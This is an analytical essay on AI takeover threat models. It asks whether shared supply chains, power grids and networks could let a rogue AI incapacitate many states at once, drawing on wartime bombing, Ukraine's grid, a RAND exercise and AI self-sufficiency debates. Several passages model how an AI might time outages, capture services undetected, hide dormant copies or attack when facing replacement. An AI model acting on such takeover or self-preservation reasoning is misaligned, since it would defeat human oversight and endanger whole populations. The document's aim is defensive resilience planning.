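A trade dispute in 2025 showed how quickly a missing part can stop a factory. In April, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare earth magnets, which go into car motors and many weapons. By the end of May, Ford had closed an American factory for a week and Suzuki had stopped making one of its cars. Supplies improved mainly because China granted licenses, and few buyers had found another producer by then.

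The second dispute concerned Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of the company at the end of September, and within days China blocked exports from its Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. Honda halted a factory in Mexico about four weeks later. The chips cost a few cents each and other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker has to test and approve a substitute before using it. China began allowing exports again in November.

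Carmakers are unusually exposed to a magnet shortage because they keep small stocks to save money. An army that already has its missiles and trucks would notice the shortage much later, when it tried to replace battle losses.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states turn such dependencies into pressure. It argues that global economic networks tend to become centralized. A bank that wants to send payments abroad gains most by joining the network that other banks already use, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

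To use a hub against other countries, a government needs authority over it, as well as laws and agencies that can make companies comply. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the service through which banks arrange international transfers, both to watch other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could watch a lot of traffic but had no legal means to make its companies cut other countries off. An AI would have no lawful authority over any hub. It would have to capture the government that has the authority or the company that runs the hub, and people would then have to keep obeying its orders.

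Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Gaining such an advantage is a much smaller aim than disempowerment. A state under sanctions may change its policy or become poorer while its government remains in charge.

Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs reinforce themselves, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work they dispute, expected networks to develop many hubs and dependence to become more equal over time. But Farrell and Newman accept that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave. Users stay with a hub only while leaving would be worse for them. After the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

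The evidence since then suggests that targets do build alternatives, but slowly. Seven years after the ZTE ban, Chinese chipmakers were still buying a third of ASML's machines. China had restricted Japan's supply of rare earths earlier, in 2010, and Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

Farrell and Newman gave the oil market as an example of a market with "no single point of control". The Hormuz crisis supports them in part, since buyers did turn to other producers. But the sellers' independence mattered less because so many of them shipped through the same strait. Governments and companies are now building or considering pipelines around it that could carry another 7 million barrels a day, at a cost of about $40 billion, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). The IEA projects that if shipping stays dangerous, the volume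 needed through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and below 2 million in 2035.

Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that many governments are also turning to electricity to make their energy supply more secure. This replaces dependence on imported fuel with other dependencies, since most countries import solar panels and batteries, and larger grids need more transformers. But a country that can no longer import solar panels has more time to adapt than one that loses its fuel imports, because it can keep using its existing panels for decades instead of relying on stored fuel.

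### Slow pressure and the premises

Globalized supply chains are strong evidence for premise 1, that many power centers share dependencies. Almost every rich state, army and large firm relies on advanced chips from Taiwan, and most also depend on imported fuel or transformers. Few have a complete domestic source for any of these.

Premise 2 holds in a weaker form. One actor can stop a supply for everyone at once, but users with large stocks run short much later than users with small ones. The actor may also have to keep blocking the supply. Iran had to keep attacking tankers for months, and exports began to recover anyway. An AI that blocked a strait or a port would have to keep it closed despite opposition from everyone who wanted it open. Destroying a factory that takes years to rebuild would not require this continued effort.

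Premise 3 requires a loss that incapacitates a center for long enough to matter, and supply interruptions alone have not come close to doing that to most states. Eight months into what the IEA calls the largest energy shock on record, its director said the world economy had shown considerable resilience. The danger is greater when a supply interruption follows another kind of failure. The widest cloud failures and blackouts ended within about a day because the equipment survived. If an attack destroyed equipment in many countries and the factories that could replace it had also stopped, the outage could be widespread and lasting.

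The effective number of centers therefore depends on the time period. Over a month, shared suppliers hardly reduce it, because most centers can manage with the supplies and equipment they already have. Over five years they could reduce it a great deal, unless the centers used the time to find other suppliers. An AI able to wait would benefit from that delay, but so would its opponents, who could ration, stockpile and repair old machines if they recognized that they were under attack. They might not recognize it, because buyers already wait four years for a transformer and could easily mistake a deliberate slowdown for an ordinary one.

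## Whether a center that loses a shared service loses its power

Governments stayed in office through the outages and shortages of recent years, but most of these were short or partial. Premise 3 requires a loss that incapacitates a center long enough for the AI to do something the center can't undo when the service returns, such as seizing the capital or taking over the chain of command. Wars are the best available test, because attackers have kept whole countries short of electricity or fuel for months.

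### Five functions that fail at different speeds

To resist an AI, a center has to know what is happening, decide what to do, communicate its decisions, use force and feed its people. The table gives the likely effects of two losses on a typical modern state.

| Function | A month without public electricity | A month without internet and mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening | Fewer reports from the public as phones die | Mostly limited to radio, messengers and the state's own sensors |
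| Deciding | Little change if leaders have a generator | Leaders can still meet, but with worse information |
| Communicating | Public networks fail within hours or days, while military radio lasts as long as its fuel | Orders still get through, but large volumes of data don't |
| Using force | Little change at first for units in the field | Units can fight locally but coordinate poorly |
| Feeding people | Severe problems with water, refrigeration and payments | Deliveries and payments become slow and unreliable |

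Decision-making is the hardest function to interrupt, because a cabinet needs only a room and a few advisers. Spain's leaders, for example, met during the 2025 blackout. Food supply is the easiest to interrupt, because it relies on millions of pumps, refrigerators and tills that nobody can quickly equip with generators.

A state can still lose its power when it fails at something that seems far from military, such as supplying food. In Petrograd in 1917, protests over bread grew until the garrison mutinied, and the tsar abdicated about a week after the protests began. Hunger was only part of the cause, since Russia had by then been fighting a disastrous war for two and a half years.

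### Endurance and overlap

Suppose center i loses a service on day aᵢ and regains it on day bᵢ. If its endurance is Eᵢ days, it is incapacitated from day aᵢ + Eᵢ until day bᵢ, or not at all if the service returns first. Several centers are all incapacitated at the same time only if

max(aᵢ + Eᵢ) < min(bᵢ)

In words, the last center to run out must do so before the first one gets the service back.

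Three hypothetical states lose a shared service on the same day. Orland's backups last 3 days, Tavis's 10 and Merrow's 60.

| Length of outage | Orland incapacitated for | Tavis incapacitated for | Merrow incapacitated for | Victories the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 3 |
| 7 days | 4 days | 0 days | 0 days | 3 |
| 30 days | 27 days | 20 days | 0 days | 2 |
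| 90 days | 87 days | 80 days | 30 days | 1 |

The seven-day outage does not reduce the number of victories the AI needs, because it still has to defeat Tavis and Merrow separately as well as the service. The 30-day outage reduces that number by one, but only if the AI can defeat Merrow during the 20 days when Orland and Tavis are both down. If Orland and Tavis instead had separate 30-day outages that began 40 days apart, Orland would recover before Tavis's outage started, and each could help the other.

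Doubling Orland's backups to six days would not change when all three states are down together. Extending Merrow's from 60 days to 100 would prevent joint incapacity even in the 90-day outage. But Merrow's backups may last far less than 60 days. If its generators need a weekly delivery from a depot that has also lost power, they will last about a week. Centers also take time to recover after a service returns, so the periods of incapacity may be longer than those in the table.

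### Ball bearings, aircraft and oil in the Second World War

During the Second World War, American air planners looked for industries whose loss would cripple Germany's war effort. Investigators later compared bombing records with factory records to assess what the attacks had achieved. Their findings, reprinted in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, describe two industries that recovered and one that did not.

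About half of Germany's ball bearings came from the area around Schweinfurt. After the first raid, in August 1943, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Germans spread production among more sites, substituted other types of bearing and drew on large stocks. They also had a four-month respite after heavy losses in October kept the bombers away. By the autumn of 1944 production had recovered, and the investigators found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Allied bombers also hit every known aircraft factory in early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 planes that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

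The bombing of Germany's oil supply turned out differently. Germany's synthetic fuel plants were making an average of 316,000 tons a month when the attacks on them began in May 1944. The heaviest bombing came after the Normandy landings in June, and by September output had fallen to 17,000 tons. As many as 350,000 people worked on repairs and new sites. The largest plant, Leuna, restarted within days after several raids, but the bombers kept coming back, and it averaged only 9% of capacity until the end of the war. Germany's fuel stocks were almost gone within six months. Early in 1945 the army massed 1,200 tanks by the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but Soviet forces overran them because the tanks had no gasoline.

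Germany's stocks of bearings lasted until production recovered, but its stocks of oil ran out before oil production could recover. The oil campaign is therefore good evidence that losing one resource can cripple an armed force if the attacker prevents repairs for longer than the stocks last. But the German government could still give orders, and Allied armies had to occupy the country to end its rule.

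The Allies never systematically bombed Germany's power stations, though the investigators thought doing so would have seriously reduced war production. Griffith, a US Air Force officer, is less sure. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) points out that factories owned 42% of Germany's generating capacity, so losing half the public supply would have reduced the country's total capacity by less than a third.

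### Attacks on electricity since 1950

In later wars American bombers did attack power systems. Griffith estimates that they destroyed about 90% of North Korea's generating capacity and 85 to 90% of North Vietnam's. Neither government gave up its war aims as a result. Both got more supplies from their allies, and North Vietnam used many portable generators. Griffith found no evidence that losing electricity had weakened North Vietnam's air defenses. He concludes that leaders and armed forces usually prepare for such losses and can carry on without the national grid.

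Iraq lost its national grid within hours on 17 January 1991. According to *Cyber Warfare and the Environment* (2025), fewer than 2% of the air attacks on strategic targets damaged or destroyed about 80% of the country's generating capacity, and the power stayed off for three months. The attacks on the grid were mainly meant to paralyze the leadership, but Griffith judges that they caused temporary confusion at most.

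Iraq's army soon lost Kuwait, though mainly because coalition forces attacked it directly. In March, with the power still out, Saddam Hussein's government crushed uprisings in the south and the north, and he ruled for another 12 years. The population suffered much more than the government did. Griffith cites an estimate that 100,000 people died of disease after the war, though the loss of electricity was only one of the causes. The rebels had lost their electricity too, and an AI with its own power supply would not have that handicap, which makes the government's survival less reassuring.

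Serbia is a more mixed case. In early May 1999, NATO strikes cut off electricity to about 70% of the country, and engineers restored most of it within a day or so. Later strikes did more lasting damage and interrupted water supplies in Belgrade. Serbian forces in Kosovo kept operating throughout, but in early June President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms and withdrew them. Historians disagree about how much the blackouts contributed, because he had also lost Russia's diplomatic support and feared a ground invasion. Attacks on infrastructure may therefore have helped force a concession, but that is much less than disempowerment, and Milošević remained in office for more than a year.

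Robert Pape, a political scientist who used to teach targeting strategy for the US Air Force, reviews the record in *Why Trump's Power-Grid Bombing Plan Risks Catastrophe* (2026). He finds that bombing civilian infrastructure, and power systems in particular, has not led populations to overthrow their governments.

### Ukraine's fifth winter under attack

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system every autumn and winter since October 2022. It had carried out 5,796 strikes on the grid by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

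Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that it could turn on when needed. IEA's *Ukraine's energy security* (2025) reports that occupation and damage removed 19 gigawatts in the first year, and that further attacks left 12 in spring 2024. Repairs then restored about 3. At the worst point of winter 2025–26, Ukraine had between 10.5 and 12 gigawatts of conventional capacity available to meet a peak demand of about 18. *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026) reports that, in August 2026, Ukraine's energy minister said the total was again 12 gigawatts.

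Other figures are higher or lower because they count different plants. Glavred's *Не лише блекаути* (2026) cites the grid operator's estimate that 57% of prewar capacity was available in October. Aris uses a prewar total of nearly 60 gigawatts, and 12 gigawatts would be only a fifth of that. By any of these counts, Ukraine has lost a very large share of its generating capacity.

The attacks have continued this autumn. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that on the night of 13 October they significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. The Starlink restriction began the same night, so Ukraine's forces had to cope with both losses at once. In November, one energy company restored power to nearly 8 million households, though that figure probably counts many of them more than once. *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this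 winter* (UA.News, 2026) reports emergency outages in Kyiv on 2 December.

In the same article, the Ukrainian research group DiXi forecasts that with mild weather and no major new losses, supply would fall short of demand in 8% of hours between November and March, by up to 2.57 gigawatts. If attacks intensified, it would fall short in 68% of hours, by up to 5.67 gigawatts. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* (2026) notes that the mild-weather forecast leaves out damage to substations, which can cut off a city even when power stations have electricity to spare.

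Civilians have suffered most. Aris reports that some homes in Kyiv fell to −10°C indoors last winter. Focus' *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Ukraine's medical facilities have solar panels and batteries, and that none could run independently for even a few hours. That claim presumably leaves out diesel generators, but it suggests that hospitals have little reserve power. The government and army have nevertheless kept working, and Global Rift concludes that the campaign has never broken Ukraine's will to fight.

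Ukraine is strong evidence that a state can keep governing and fighting through years of serious damage to a system it shares with its people. But the damage has been partial, and most customers have had electricity for at least part of the day. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) says that the system avoided collapse last winter but remains highly vulnerable. A state with no public electricity for a year would find it much harder to keep governing and fighting.

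### No war has tested the loss of everyone's help

Ukraine has been able to import electricity from its neighbors. These imports averaged about 775 megawatts until mid-January 2026, then rose to more than 1,700 after the government raised the price limit, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter*. Ukraine and Moldova together can import at most 2,450 megawatts (RBC-Ukraine's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне*, 2026), less than a seventh of Ukraine's peak demand. Foreign money, weapons and spare parts have probably mattered more. Factories in countries that Russia was not bombing made most of those weapons and parts.

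An AI that struck every country at once could remove this help. Griffith concludes that attacking electricity achieves little, except in a long war against a self-sufficient country with no outside assistance, where he thinks losing power could seriously slow weapons production. A global attack would leave every country without outside assistance, and few modern countries are self-sufficient. The wars are therefore better evidence of whether a single state can survive than of whether many could survive a simultaneous attack.

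Most of these attackers also relied on bombs and missiles, and each could strike only a limited number of places in a week. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main constraint has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will ease. That would allow more attacks at once, but it wouldn't by itself make the damage outlast the victims' backups.

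### Armed forces on public power and commercial networks

Armies in the field carry their own generators and fuel. A 2026 analysis of Iran, summarized by StratNews Global, found that missile launchers and drones need little electricity, that many are mobile, and that the army can store diesel for long periods. Water, food and health services there depend far more on the grid. Iran's armed forces would therefore lose little of their ability to fight in the first weeks of a blackout.

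Permanent bases are more exposed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported in 2009 that 31 of the military's 34 most critical assets relied mainly on commercial electricity. A year earlier, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned that backup generators often had too little fuel and did not give priority to the most important equipment. The military has since tightened its requirements. The US Army now requires its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for 14 days without outside help. A federal law requires power for critical missions to be available 99.9% of the time by 2030, which allows about nine hours of outages a year.

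Fourteen days is about twenty times as long as Spain took to restore its grid in 2025, but a small fraction of the wait for a large transformer. A base that has never switched off its outside power for a day also can't be sure it meets these requirements.

About an hour before Russia's ground invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military and civilians across Europe used the network. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. A Ukrainian official first called the attack a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army mainly used landlines and had the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine's forces went on to hold Kyiv.

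### How nuclear command stays separate

Of the publicly documented arrangements, those for nuclear forces are the most separate from shared services. The United States has its own warning satellites and radars, underground launch centers with backup power, and aircraft that can pass on orders if ground sites fail. One US system that sent messages to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

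Even when nuclear forces are separated from public networks, a single fault within them can affect many weapons at once. In October 2010, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming disrupted communication between launch crews and 50 missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have controlled the missiles through a backup system.

The separation is also incomplete, because some American warning and communications satellites serve ordinary forces as well as nuclear ones. Governments keep most of the details secret, so outsiders can't rule out other shared parts. Even a fully isolated nuclear force would preserve only part of a state's power. It could threaten retaliation, but it couldn't pump water or pay the police. And if the AI ran in data centers all over the world, striking them might not be worth the destruction.

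### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Wars show how centers cope when they know who is attacking them, but a RAND exercise explored what might happen when they don't. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the two-hour exercise, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers.

The first turn began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and nobody understood why.

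The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to be ready for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. The players did identify some measures that made sense in either case, including better protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centers.

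Many players thought that present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread so far. In all four runs, players doubted that the government could shut down only the most dangerous systems, and they wanted backups for critical infrastructure. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

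In this scenario, the government's first problem was not knowing what was happening. It still had its armed forces but might have sent them against the wrong opponent, and more fuel or generators would not have reduced that risk. There is also no agreed procedure for recognizing such an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

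A tabletop exercise is good at exposing missing plans and conflicts between options, because people have to choose with limited time and information. It can't show how likely the events are or whether an AI could cause them. RAND's designers wrote the AI's spread into the script, so the players' pessimism about stopping it partly reflects that choice. The exercise also couldn't test whether the government would still be able to make decisions, because the advisers had a working meeting room, a chairperson and expert briefings.

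Current or former US officials filled only 17 of the 50 player places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In one run, all the players were officials. Girven, writing about RAND's wider series of 52 runs across nine scenarios, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

RAND is considering new runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker. If those players still disagreed about what to do, or still thought an effective response was impossible, quickly identifying the attacker would not be enough to keep a government in control.

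## Whether an AI could attack what it also depends on

An AI that blacked out a continent would also cut the power to its own data centers there. American bombers did not depend on Iraqi electricity, so past wars are little help in judging whether an attacker could survive losing something it shares with its victims. Premise 4 is that the AI could survive such a loss, or would not need to cause one.

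### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He argues that an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. His purpose is defensive, since people could also switch these off to stop an AI that had escaped their control. Shutting down data centers would probably harm people the least, and cutting off power the most.

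Some of these losses would affect an AI much sooner than others. Without power, it would stop when its backup ran out. Without new advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, it could run for years on the servers it already had. States could also keep using the servers they had, so cutting off the supply would do them little immediate harm. The outages that would hurt people soonest would generally hurt the AI soonest too.

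What matters is which side's backups last longer. If an outage lasts L days, a center's endurance is E days and the AI's is A days, the AI is running while the center is incapacitated for

min(L, A) − E days

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose an AI has its own power for 14 days and causes a 30-day blackout. It has 11 days to act against Orland, whose backups last three days, and four days against Tavis, whose backups last ten. Merrow, with 60 days of backups, is still working when the AI shuts down.

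### How long until AI doesn't need people?

Fuel and spare servers can't keep an AI running indefinitely if nobody can repair the power station. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR proposed the idea of "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died.

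In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debate when AI might no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hands. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, and he thinks robots are nowhere near matching this. Cotra suspects that robots' software is worse than their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing hardware much more useful.

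Lee also worries about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person to do the rest. Those people would have to be on site, so a mine in Chile would still need someone there.

Lee's third reason is that physical products spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

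*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But most of these robots can't do much useful work, and customers buy them largely for research or marketing. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

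If output is steady, the number of working robots eventually equals annual output multiplied by the average working life, so repairs matter a lot. At 3 million a year, robots that last ten years would add up to a workforce of 30 million. If they lasted one year, there would be 3 million, and if they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, fewer than 60,000. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, so humanoid robots seem unlikely to replace all those people by 2030, even after a breakthrough. Her ten-year forecast is harder to rule out, because Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots will help build more robots.

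The fourth issue is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that this could eventually happen but suspects it would take decades.

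### An AI that still needs some people

Full self-sufficiency matters most for an AI that would kill everyone. Cotra writes that AIs that did so before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". But an AI that wanted control could leave people alive to do the work, as conquerors usually have. Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

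Cotra therefore also considers a weaker milestone, in which an AI population needs only a limited number of human workers. These workers would need no special expertise and might wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks this will become technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world.

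The number of people an AI needs matters because a workforce of tens of millions could strike, sabotage equipment or stay at home. Cotra observes that if an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on a small group of coerced or willing workers. The other centers of power would then lose one of their best means of resistance, withholding labor.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats independence from people as a matter of degree. She calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they can produce some output there without people, however slowly. She thinks AI may already be close to adequate in AI research, but expects it to reach that point later in AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. Even with adequate production, an AI couldn't run for long without people if its chips wore out faster than machines could replace them.

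### Keeping a small part running, or making the outage short

An AI might not need to protect everything it runs on. If it kept 1% of its hardware running on a private power supply, 3 million of the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's illustration would remain, more than the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces. But those copies would need working networks to do anything outside the building. A data center that still had power during a blackout would also be easy to find, and soldiers could cut its cables or fuel deliveries.

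The AI could also let itself be switched off. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies might survive on ordinary devices and start again once people restored power and networks. But the AI couldn't take advantage of its opponents' weakness while it was off, so shutting down would help it survive an outage without helping it win.

The AI might also need only a brief outage. It could then leave repairs to its victims, who would want to get hospitals and water pumps working again and would restore the AI's electricity in the process. But governments have stayed in control through short outages, such as the Iberian blackout. A short outage would help the AI only if it were ready to do something decisive within those hours and had working machines or human allies to do it.

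Both plans work best against centers with little endurance. An AI would need to keep its own equipment running for more than two weeks to gain anything from cutting the power to a base that meets the US Army's 14-day standard.

### Taking over services that people hand to it

The AI could avoid the problem by capturing a service and keeping it running. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the AI may not even have to seize anything. MIRI is an American nonprofit that mainly tries to persuade humanity to stop building more powerful AI, but the essay gives only its author's views. The essay predicts that people will willingly put superintelligent AI, which far surpasses them in every intellectual ability, in charge of much of the economy and infrastructure. The AI could then use those resources to build power supplies and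 supply chains that people don't oversee.

The essay's main reason for expecting AI to run important services is competition. Suppose two investment firms have equally good trading AIs, but one checks every recommendation before acting while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs really are better than human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money. The same pressure would apply to power companies, hospitals and armies. The system most capable of threatening humanity would also tend to be the most useful one available, so it would probably already be running many important services.

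The argument is more persuasive about delegation than about loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people who delegate decisions may still be able to reverse them or replace the system. A power company could let an AI balance its grid while keeping engineers who could do it by hand. Competition would press the company to lay off those engineers, but regulators could require it to keep them, as they require airlines to carry pilots.

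### How capture changes the number of victories

Disabling a shared service starts every center's backups running down at once, and everyone can see that something is wrong. Capturing the service instead leaves the backup fuel unused and lets the AI keep its electricity and the staff who maintain the equipment. But the AI has to keep control for as long as it wants to use the service, whereas an attacker who destroys a transformer has nothing more to do.

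A service with more customers is more valuable to capture but harder to capture secretly. Suppose each of n customers independently has a one in a thousand chance per day of noticing the capture, and whoever notices can warn all the others. The chance that nobody notices for T days is then 0.999^(nT).

| Customers watching independently | Unnoticed for 30 days | Unnoticed for a year |
|---|---|---|
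| 1 | 97% | 69% |
| 5 | 86% | 16% |
| 50 | 22% | Practically 0% |

But if all fifty customers relied on the same monitoring product, they would count as one observer, and the AI's chance of staying hidden for a year would rise to 69%. Even if a customer detected the AI, its warning might not get through if the AI had taken over the customers' email.

Discovering that an AI has captured a shared service helps a power center only if the center can stop using that service. Suppose Orland and Tavis both run their payments, records and military orders on a captured service, but only Tavis has a fallback. Until they find out, capturing that one service may give the AI power over both. Once they do, Tavis switches to its fallback, and the AI has to defeat Tavis separately. Orland must either keep using the service the AI controls or go without one.

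Capturing a service doesn't automatically disempower its users. An AI that ran a country's power grid could threaten to turn it off, but doing so might harm the AI too. It would have more leverage if it could cut off selected customers, as happened in October 2026, when the speed limit on Starlink terminals in Ukraine disabled many Ukrainian drones.

### Whether the owners could disconnect

People who want to stop a captured service face the attacker's problem too, because they also depend on the service. MIRI gives the example of a 1931 proposal to cut all electric power in the United States for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the government settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI argues that shutting down AI would be harder still, because many people would deny the danger. The harm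 from a shutdown would also grow with each new system. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean letting 100 more people die each week.

An honor for a dead inventor is a weak test, though. During the 2025 fire at South Korea's government data center, officials shut down hundreds of undamaged systems, but the danger was obvious and one government owned the building. MIRI's pessimism is more convincing when the danger is disputed and a shutdown needs the consent of many owners or countries.

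RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggests that even one government might struggle to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a list of what to unplug and didn't have one. They would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the equipment, some of them abroad. The players also wanted to know how much harm their own emergency measures would do. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, since an AI might have compromised the remote controls.

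Gruetzemacher sorts possible responses into three classes. Class 0, the mildest, affects at most a single facility. Class 1 covers measures such as closing cloud regions or cutting networks, and class 2 means shutting down power and production, knowing that this would cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines some of the most drastic options, including a global internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher notes that partial disconnection could still disrupt an AI, although the AI would probably continue to spread elsewhere.

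People would also have to remove the AI before reconnecting anything, or they would soon face the same threat again. Removing it could take much longer than the shutdown itself, and every day without power or networks would add to the pressure to give up.

Gruetzemacher proposes some ways to make disconnection easier. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received authorization from equipment that people control, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass. But if all robots needed authorization from one service, its failure would stop every robot at once. Separate authorization services for each country or industry would limit the damage.

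### Would resilience deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience could deter an AI from trying to take power. If society can cope without its networks or public electricity for a while, leaders are more likely to carry out a threat to switch them off, so the AI would be less sure of winning.

Whether this works depends on what the AI has to lose. Let s be its estimated chance of success and w the value it places on holding back, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0. An AI that maximizes its expected result attacks if

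s > w

Suppose an AI expects to achieve half of what it wants by cooperating, so w is 0.5. If resilience lowers the chance that an attack would succeed from 60% to 30%, the AI no longer has a reason to attack. But if it expects people to replace it next month with a system that has different goals, w might be only 0.02, and a 30% chance of success is still far better than cooperating. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems that expect to be replaced soon "may take significant risks".

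In this model, a lower chance of success deters the AI, but uncertainty about that chance doesn't by itself. An AI that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50% will act as if the chance were 30%. Uncertainty would deter an AI that disliked unknown odds, or one that could wait and learn more. Waiting would give people time to prepare, but it could also bring the AI closer to self-sufficiency.

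*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is more pessimistic about deterrence. It models an AI that has no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense and that people might shut down. If confronting people would bring the AI only a finite loss, its best policy will almost always favor confronting them at some point. "Almost always" here means for almost all the goals the AI could have, but developers don't choose goals at random from that range. Training might produce one of the exceptions, or an AI that is averse to gaining power at people's expense. The result is a good reason not to rely on deterrence alone, but it isn't an estimate of how often real systems would attack.

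Deterrence also assumes that the AI judges its chances well. One that overestimated its abilities might attack and lose, doing great harm to everyone. And deterrence has to work on every capable system. If 100 systems each independently had a 1% chance of attacking anyway, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%.

Deterrence also cannot prevent what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people gradually lose control because they depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. In that case no AI has decided to attack, so there is no attacker to deter. Keeping staff who can run a grid or a hospital by hand would help against both slow capture and a deliberate attack.

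Some forms of resilience would also help the AI. A public grid that restarted in two hours instead of sixteen would be better for hospitals, but also for an AI that had caused the blackout and needed the power back. Fuel and generators at the hospitals would not help the AI in this way, and would let officials leave the grid off for longer.

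## Where real independence survives

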